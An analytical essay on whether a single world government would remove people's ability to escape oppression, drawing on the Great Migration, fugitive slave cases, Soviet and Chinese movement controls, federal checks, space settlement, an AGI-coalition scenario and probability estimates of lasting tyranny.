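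The blog post *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that in the imaginary model Nozick started from, people can leave a world or create a new one without effort or loss. He knew that real people become attached to their communities. Telling someone to leave a community where she has spent her life is much harsher than telling a newcomer not to join. He suggested that members could sign contracts entitling them to compensation if the community changed, which they could spend on moving. He left other problems open, such as whether someone can leave while she still owes the community for her education, and how to ensure children know that other ways of life exist.

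Nobody in Nozick's utopia can leave the central authority. Nozick asked how people could make sure that it did its job and nothing more, but he set the question aside because he had nothing to add to the usual literature on checks and balances. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, quoted in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, thinks Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy, because people could achieve his utopia outside a state but not within one. If he is right, people could not achieve it under a world authority. But without any authority, a strong community could conquer a weak one or lock its members in.

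### Leaving the South

The Great Migration shows how valuable internal exit can be. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black Americans left the South to escape lynch mobs, poverty, Jim Crow segregation laws and rules that kept most of them from voting. The share of Black Americans living in the South fell from about nine in ten to just over half. The migrants had to pay a train fare, but they needed no passport or visa because they were moving within one country.

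Southern officials tried to keep Black workers from leaving, because landowners wanted cheap labour. Police in some towns pulled Black passengers off trains, and Macon, Georgia, charged anyone recruiting workers for northern employers $25,000 for a licence. But a town could do little to stop people who walked to the next station. Federal courts sometimes helped poor migrants of any race. In 1941 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that made it a crime to bring a penniless person into the state.

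Most migrants earned much more in the North and could vote there, but they didn't escape racism. White mobs attacked Black neighbourhoods in Chicago in 1919, and 38 people died in the fighting, 23 of them Black. The migrants also still lived under the federal government, whose housing officials generally refused to insure mortgages in Black districts from the 1930s.

The migration slowly helped some of the people who stayed behind. Northern politicians who needed Black votes had a reason to support the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The departures also pushed Southern landowners to compete for workers, but they pushed landowners to replace workers with machinery too. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found that landowners bought more machinery in counties that lost many Black workers after the Mississippi flood of 1927.

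### When federal marshals came to Boston

Before the Civil War, enslaved people who reached a free northern state were often still in danger. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal officials pursued them. A commissioner decided each case without a jury, and the accused couldn't testify. The commissioner received $10 if he sent the person back and $5 if he didn't. Anyone who helped a fugitive risked a $1,000 fine and six months in prison.

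In 1854 federal officers arrested Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia and found work in Boston. A crowd tried and failed to break him out of the courthouse. Soldiers then marched him to a ship past tens of thousands of angry people. Supporters later bought his freedom, and he spent his last years in Canada.

Wisconsin tried harder to protect fugitives. A Milwaukee crowd freed Joshua Glover from jail in 1854, and the state's supreme court declared the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court overruled it in 1859. By then Glover's rescuers had helped him reach Canada, where slavery was illegal and American marshals had no authority. Even Canada wasn't completely safe. In 1860 a Toronto court approved the extradition of John Anderson, who had killed a man while escaping from Missouri, but another court freed him on a technicality.

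Many people in Boston hated slavery in 1854, but they couldn't stop the federal government from returning Anthony Burns to slavery in Virginia. Chicago in 1919 was much less friendly to Black newcomers, but the federal government wasn't sending them back to Mississippi. Under an oppressive singleton, every city would be as unable to protect fugitives as Boston was, and they couldn't escape to another country as people fleeing slavery had escaped to Canada.

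### Villagers who needed permission

Some central governments have closed internal exits altogether. The Soviet Union introduced internal passports in December 1932, during a famine, and gave few to peasants. The next month, Stalin and his prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region of southern Russia. By early March the police had caught about 220,000 people and sent more than 186,000 of them home, where many had been starving. Most collective farmers had no passport until the 1970s.

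In 1958, China began to register every household as rural or urban. City shops sold rationed grain only to registered residents, so a villager who slipped into a city during the famine that followed might find nothing to eat. The government has since relaxed these rules a great deal. Well over 150 million rural people now work away from their home areas, but many still struggle to get their children into state schools where they work.

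Both governments wanted to keep labour on the farms and hungry people out of the cities. A world government could have similar motives, especially during a shortage. It might also keep movement legal but prevent families from renting a flat or buying food in a new region, so that they have to go home.

### Can people tie the authority's hands?

A singleton that guaranteed free movement within its borders would be the only authority able to enforce that guarantee, so it could also withdraw it. The usual answer is to design the singleton so that no one person or faction can withdraw the guarantee alone.

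Regions could keep their own armed forces. Albert Einstein argued in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, which would make war between countries much harder but leave a region unable to defend a fugitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state could leave national armies in place as long as it could command a collective response to threats. A region that refused to hand over a dissident would then have its own soldiers to back the refusal.

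Those soldiers could also protect a local tyrant. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students inside. The president's power to take over the Guard made the students safer, but a worse president could have used it against them. If the Guard had been strong enough to defy the federal government, Arkansas would have become something like a rival state. A world whose regions can defy the centre probably isn't a singleton on Bostrom's definition, so this remedy may work only by ending the singleton.

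According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Daniel Deudney considers a top-down world state impractical. He proposes a "negarchic" order instead, in which the members of a federation restrain one another without a hierarchy above them. His historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states had their own militias, the federal army was small, and the constitution divided power so that neither the central government nor any single state could easily dominate.

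That system kept the peace between the states for over seventy years, then broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. It also did nothing for enslaved people, since the original constitution required free states to return those who escaped. The southern states would not have joined without that protection. Governments that agree not to attack one another can also promise to return one another's fugitives, as the Allies did at Yalta. So an agreement among regions not to attack one another would protect people only if the regions also had to respect a right to leave.

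Another possibility is to give regions a veto, but this can go wrong. In 1922 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching, and southern senators filibustered it until the Senate gave up. They blocked later bills the same way, so a minority of states could prevent the national government from protecting people who lived there. Poland went further and let any single member of parliament block any law. Foreign governments bribed members, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

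A narrower veto might do better. Laws that close a regional border or recall fugitives could require every region's consent, while laws that open a border could require only a majority. An oppressive majority would find it hard to trap people, and a single region couldn't stop the others from opening a border to let people escape. But even a good government may need to restrict movement during an epidemic, and an oppressive one could falsely claim an emergency. A ruler who controlled the army could also ignore the veto.

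A world authority could also have an expiry date. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends making major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless somebody renews them. His example is Intelsat, the US-led organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members set it up in 1964 under interim agreements, then negotiated permanent ones that took effect in 1973 and reduced American control.

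Intelsat's members were independent countries that could have refused to renew it. A ruler who has taken control of the body that decides on renewal doesn't face that risk. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament for four years. In 1937 the parliament, which by then had no opposition members, renewed the law. In 1943 Hitler extended it himself.

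### A coalition in charge of AI

A few governments might end up running the world without setting out to create a world state. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suppose that the first project to build AGI quickly produces AI far more capable than people, and that the project's board has the final say over what the AI systems do. The project could then build an army very quickly, disarm other countries and stop them from developing similar systems. It would then be, in effect, a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is plausible enough to plan for, but they don't claim that it will happen.

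In that case, they would prefer the project to belong to a coalition of democracies rather than to a company or a single government. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries wouldn't have too much power. If votes depended on population, a country might take control by rapidly creating digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was, and the members would agree in advance to renegotiate it.

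They support the coalition with a calculation. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader is in charge, the risk is 20%. If n leaders would all have to agree, the risk is 0.2^n, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

This multiplication works only if the leaders' temptations are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a war or terrorist campaign that would tempt all four at once, and each leader's total risk, including that 5%, were still 20%, the chance that all four want autocracy would be about 5.1%, more than thirty times the original figure. If all four always thought alike, the chance would be 20%, and the extra countries would add no protection.

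One reader of the note gave a reason to expect this kind of connection. People often agree more with foreigners who share their ideology than with political opponents in their own country. If national governments controlled a world government, voters might treat every national election as a fight over the world, and the same movement could win in several countries at once. The reader wanted a design that could survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

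The result also depends on how many leaders are needed and how many there are to choose from. MacAskill and Hadshar list eight countries that might join, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. The 0.16% applies if four particular leaders would all have to agree. If any four of the eight could take over, the chance that at least four want to is about 5.6%, even if each leader's wish to do so is independent of the others'. If five were needed, it would be about 1%. The risk also grows as leaders change. With four new leaders every five years, a risk of 0.16% each time adds up to about 3% over a century.

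A coalition would probably still be safer than one leader. Under each of these assumptions except complete agreement, the calculation puts the risk well below 20%. But it covers only autocracy that the members vote for. If most of the computers were in one country, its government might be able to seize them without asking its partners.

The plan does much less for people outside the coalition, whose eight countries contain only about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that including everybody would make authoritarian rule more likely, because in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in likely member countries. They want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. But if the coalition broke its promise, a Nigerian, for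 example, could not vote against it or move beyond its reach.

### Do federal limits last?

Somin doubts that a constitution would hold a world government back for long. In the Cato Institute version of his essay, he points out that central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, because crises seem to call for it and politicians defend the rights of states only when it suits them. He also argues that small risks add up. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he writes, the chance over a century would be 37%. The correct figure is about 63% (37% is the chance that it would still be a democracy), so his assumption supports a stronger conclusion than he drew.

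But much of the growth that worries Somin came from wars with other countries. Canada introduced a federal income tax in 1917 to help pay for the First World War, and Australia's national government took over income tax from the states in 1942. A singleton would have no foreign wars to pay for, although an epidemic or a revolt might have the same effect. Federal limits can also last. Switzerland has been a federal state since 1848, and its cantons still set their own income taxes.

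More central power isn't always bad for people who want to leave. The US federal government had to overrule the southern states to end Jim Crow, and federal judges kept California open to the poor. But the federal government had earlier overruled Wisconsin to send people back into slavery. Somin's evidence shows that a world government would probably gain power over its regions, but it doesn't show how the government would use that power.

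### Leaving for space

If people could settle beyond the Earth, they might escape the world government entirely, and that government would no longer be a singleton. But someone has to launch the settlers, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard. A settlement founded under a singleton would probably begin as one of its provinces.

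Very few people could emigrate to Mars. Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight only about once every 26 months. If a thousand ships left each time with a hundred passengers aboard each ship, they would carry 100,000 people, less than a third of the number born on Earth in a day.

Those who arrived might also be less free. In *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell warns that settlements in space could easily become tyrannies. Someone has to manufacture the air, and whoever controls the supply can threaten everyone who breathes it. A dissident on Earth can hide in a forest, but nobody can survive outside a Martian settlement without equipment that other people make and maintain. Cockell thinks settlers could reduce the danger by planning for liberty from the start, for example by dividing oxygen production among many independent producers.

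Deudney is much more pessimistic. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that large-scale expansion into space would probably make both despotism and human extinction more likely. A government that dominated the space around Earth could use its position to rule everyone on Earth. Independent settlements might go to war with Earth, and the technology for steering an asteroid away from a planet could also steer one towards it. He recommends that humanity put off colonizing space for the foreseeable future.

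Cockell's remedies might protect settlers from their own leaders, but they wouldn't make a settlement independent of Earth. If it relied on Earth for spare parts and medicines, a singleton could withhold shipments until the settlers returned a fugitive. A settlement that could supply itself would be much safer. Even with only a few thousand people, it could shelter some dissidents and broadcast what Earth's rulers had banned, much as Dutch printers published books that were illegal in France. A singleton that expected this would have good reason to keep its settlements dependent.

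## Do the dangers of a divided world outweigh the loss?

Rival powers can shelter refugees and arm rebels, but they also fight wars, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. A dissident who escapes to a free country could still die in a war between it and the country she fled. Anyone deciding whether to accept a world government has to weigh the refuge that rivals provide against the damage they might do.

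### Wars between rivals

In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the international relations scholar Campbell Craig explains why nuclear weapons have revived interest in a world state. Nuclear war remains possible as long as separate countries keep these weapons, and only an authority strong enough to disarm them could rule it out permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other during the Cold War because each expected retaliation. But they came close to war over Cuba in 1962, in a dispute that Craig thinks did not involve either country's basic security. Without a world state, deterrence would have to keep working indefinitely, even when there are false alarms or leaders panic.

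If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century is about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. We can't tell from history which figure is closer to the truth. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even with a 1% yearly risk, the world would have had about a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 81 years.

But a world government might not end war. It could face civil wars, as the United States did in 1861, and creating it might require a terrible war. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could unite Europe, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the union would prevent for ages. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that nuclear weapons made a world government urgently necessary, and that the only way to get one was to wage war on the Soviet Union.

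### A weapon that anyone could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (useful inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and it could not be uninvented. He imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

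His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes.
- Nobody can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
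- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

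Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. If the police stopped 99% of them, about 80 would still get through. Civilization might survive the loss of 80 cities, but if each attacker could release a disease that kills billions, the police would have to stop every one of them.

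Governments might have to watch everyone to stop nearly all attackers. Bostrom describes a device that people would wear around their necks, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers. Officers would step in when the software flagged something suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income. Every country would need such a system, because an attacker could work from any country without one. A world authority might therefore have to impose it on countries that value privacy. It might also have to do so before anyone knows of a specific danger, since the first attack could come only hours or days after people learn of it.

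The dangers of a divided world are the strongest argument for a singleton, but the surveillance system meant to prevent them would also make a bad singleton much harder to resist. Zhang Liang, who tried to kill China's first emperor, lived unnoticed in a provincial town for ten years, which he couldn't have done if he had been made to wear a camera. Bostrom warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure", but he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers.

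Other black balls would call for less surveillance. If a new weapon let a country destroy its rival safely by striking first, inspectors would need to watch military bases but not ordinary homes. If global warming were far worse than it is, governments could fine polluters after the fact. Both problems might require an authority that can overrule countries, but it could leave most dissidents alone. A world government would not help with some inventions. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. If they had wrongly concluded that it was safe, a world government might have trusted them and gone ahead with the test too.

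Countries can also reduce some of these dangers without a world government. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for researchers, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Such measures protect only against dangers somebody has foreseen, but they do dissidents very little harm.

### Is a world state inevitable, or fairer?

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that the world will end up with one authority with the only legitimate right to use organized violence. He thinks the struggle for recognition, in which individuals and groups want others to accept them as equals, drives people towards it. A weak country can't count on being treated as an equal while a powerful one is free to invade it. As Craig explains it, weak countries will come to see that they must either submit to the powerful or join a state that protects them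 all. Such a state could leave their cultures and local politics alone as long as it stopped them from going to war.

If Wendt is right about recognition, a world tyranny should be unstable, because the people it humiliated would keep struggling against it. But people can struggle for a long time without winning, especially against a ruler who no longer needs human soldiers.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond human free will. People could see where events were heading and choose differently. A world state could also be inevitable without being good. But if it were inevitable, opposing it would be pointless, and people who fear tyranny should work on limiting its powers instead.

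In *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004), the political theorist Luis Cabrera argues on moral grounds for democratic institutions above national governments, leading eventually to a world state. If all people matter equally, he argues, their prospects should not depend so heavily on where they were born, and governments that answer to their own citizens can't be relied on to treat foreigners fairly. The Irish famine shows that people can starve even when they share a government with a rich region. But a democratic world government would at least give a vote to a poor person in Malawi, who now has none in any rich country.

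### Kant's despotism

Immanuel Kant is the best-known opponent of a single world power, although his ideal was a world republic of free and equal people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this ideal was out of reach in his time. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a federation of free republics that would keep their independence and agree not to fight one another. Even without a federation, he preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

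Kant feared that a world government would become a despotism its subjects couldn't resist, and that it would then collapse into anarchy because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. In 1795 a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta. A government can now send an order anywhere in less than a second, so distance is much less likely to bring down a world despotism, and people today have more reason than Kant did to fear that it would last.

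Craig replies to Kant that eighteenth-century wars could not have killed everyone, so a divided world is more dangerous now than it was then. Thomas Hobbes thought that people needed a government above them much more than governments did, because states protected their subjects' work even while they quarrelled with one another. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument too, because a state can protect very little in a nuclear war.

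The other reply comes from Daniel Deudney, whose federal proposals rely on members restraining one another. Rulers often use foreign threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would face no foreign threats. This is a good reason to think a free world government might stay free longer than a free country does, but it offers much less reassurance once a tyrant has taken over.

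### Can the major powers manage by agreement?

Somin thinks world government is unnecessary because a few major powers can solve most global problems together. In his Cato Institute essay, he points out that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases. Each has a reason to keep an agreement, because it is so large that the others would probably abandon the agreement if it cheated. He also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer.

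The Montreal Protocol was a fairly easy case. Companies could replace most of the harmful gases at a reasonable cost, and a country that cheated gained no military advantage. Nuclear disarmament mainly needed two countries to agree, yet the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the United States and Russia still have thousands each. Having few parties doesn't help much when each fears being defenceless if the other cheats.

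Somin replies that disagreement can paralyse a world government too, unless it is a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy. But a democratic world government could outvote a reluctant country, while a treaty usually binds only the countries that sign it. If anyone could make a doomsday weapon, one country outside the treaty might be enough to ruin everybody. The major powers could force such a country to comply, acting together much as the Allies did when they returned Soviet refugees. But these powers could later fall out, as the Allies did, and some people might escape.

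### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

A few writers have put numbers on the danger. Their estimates differ partly because they are about different events.

| Who | What would happen | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government appears within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | None | 5% |
| Caplan | The same | The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
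| Caplan | The same | The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone permanently entrenches totalitarian rule, starting within roughly a century | None | 0.3% |
| Somin | Global totalitarianism within a century or two | A world government exists | Far below 50% |
| David Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the future and causes vast suffering | None | Perhaps over 1% |

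All of these are personal judgments. Nobody has measured the risk, because no totalitarian world government has ever existed.

Caplan's figures, which 80,000 Hours quotes in full, can't tell us how dangerous a peaceful union of the world would be. He puts the chance of lasting tyranny at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, which is 250 times his 0.1% for a world whose countries remain independent. But the 25% covers worlds that a tyrant united by conquest as well as worlds that united peacefully and went bad later. The 0.1% is low almost by definition, since a world government can hardly rule countries that remain independent. The figures also imply that Caplan sees at most a 20% chance of the number of countries falling to one, because 25% of 20% already accounts for his overall 5% estimate of lasting tyranny.

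He also thinks that much depends on who controls new technology. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, he would lower his 5% estimate to 3% if people were free to make their own reproductive choices, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated the screening extensively.

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of permanent rule by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology will make it possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The result is about 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 330. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), also from 80,000 Hours, puts the risk at "much less than 1%".

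An earlier version of the calculation gave about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10% chance that AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that the regime makes its rule permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* says it was updated in response to feedback. The estimate is now about a hundred times higher, although the danger itself did not grow that much in the meantime. Multiplying several small guesses can make the result look much more precise than it is.

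Althaus, who has written about the dangers of malevolent leaders, responded to the figure of 1 in 30,000. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but thinks one could quite possibly control a smaller part. 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist a totalitarian power, while Althaus points out that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He also worries that fanatics would refuse to reconsider their beliefs and might think their enemies deserve to suffer.

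His worry doesn't require a singleton. Free countries might survive beside a permanent tyranny and decide that a war to end it would do too much harm. The people inside would get little help from the rival powers across the border, as is true of North Koreans now.

### Falling into tyranny and getting out

At Somin's 1% yearly risk, a democratic world government would probably become a dictatorship within a century. But the harm also depends on how long the dictatorship lasts.

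Suppose a free government has a 1% chance of falling to tyranny each year, and a tyranny has a 2% chance of ending. Free governments then last 100 years on average and tyrannies last 50, so in the long run people spend a third of the time under tyranny. In general, this share is f / (f + r), where f is the yearly chance of falling and r is the yearly chance of recovering. If tyrannies instead have only a 0.1% chance of ending each year, they last 1,000 years on average, and people spend 91% of the time under them.

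Losing rivals matters mainly because it could lower r. No foreign army could remove the tyrant, and no neighbour could shelter rebels. The effect on f is less clear, and f might even fall if Deudney is right about foreign threats. But if f halved to 0.5% a year and r were 0.1%, people would still spend 83% of the time under tyranny. For that share to return to a third, f would have to fall to 0.05%, a twentieth of its original level.

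It is much harder to say how far r would fall. In Svolik's count, foreign intervention removed only about 5% of the dictators who lost power. If losing rivals cut r by 5%, from 2% to 1.9%, the time under tyranny would rise from 33% to 34%. The true effect is probably larger, because the count leaves out indirect foreign help and because many coups replace one tyrant with another, but nobody has shown that r would fall as low as 0.1%.

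The harm from a lower r also takes time to appear. Starting from a free government, the chance of living under tyranny ten years later is about 9% if r is 2% and 10% if r is 0.1%. After a century, the chances are 32% and 61% respectively. Someone who cares mostly about the next few years could reasonably ignore the difference, but it would matter to her grandchildren.

These figures assume that neither rate changes. If rulers became harder to remove the longer they stayed, as MacAskill fears, one of the tyrannies might eventually become permanent. The formula also leaves out an advantage of having many countries. If a third of them are tyrannies at any given time, the others can still take in refugees, whereas under a singleton everyone could lose their freedom at once.

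### What would tip the balance?

To illustrate how beliefs about war and tyranny combine, suppose a divided world has a 20% chance this century of a war or attack that kills half of humanity. Suppose also that a world government would cut this chance to 2% but add a 10% chance of a tyranny that makes everyone's life half as good.

We can measure the losses in years of normal life for all of humanity. If the catastrophe keeps the population at half its size for a century, the loss is 50 years. The loss from a century of tyranny is also 50 years. The average loss is then 10 years in the divided world (20% of 50) and 6 years under the world government (2% of 50 plus 10% of 50). The table shows the losses if the tyranny or the damage from the war lasts longer.

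| Tyranny lasts | War damage lasts | Average loss, divided world | Average loss, world government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 years | 100 years | 10 years | 51 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years | 60 years |

The world government does better if the tyranny and the war damage last equally long, because it is more likely to prevent a war than to cause a tyranny. If people recover from the war in a century, the divided world does better when the tyranny lasts more than 180 years. If the tyranny lasted 1,000 years, the world government would be worth having only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 1.8 percentage points. With Caplan's 25% instead of the 10%, the world government's average loss would be 126 years.

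Extinction would change the answer, because nobody could recover from it. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the tyranny were permanent, the divided world would lose 20% of the future on average, and the world government would lose 7%, or 12% if life under the tyranny were worth nothing. The divided world would be better only if the tyranny were nearly twice as bad as extinction, which means most people under it would be better off dead. 80,000 Hours thinks a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this comparison applies mainly to inventions that could kill everyone.

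The case for a world government is therefore strongest for someone who expects a technology that could end humanity and thinks tyrants eventually fall. Someone who thinks humanity would recover from its worst wars, but might never escape a tyrant with perfect surveillance, should prefer rival powers. Both would have to change their minds if a world government couldn't prevent the wars, or if the major powers could prevent them without one.

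Waiting also has an advantage, because a divided world can still unite later, while people under a bad singleton may never get the chance to divide it. Caplan thinks that people underrate moderation and inaction, and he fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. Bostrom replies that waiting has its own dangers. If governments build a surveillance system in a calm period, they have time to add safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its use. After a few cities have been destroyed, frightened people might accept a much worse system from whoever offered it first.
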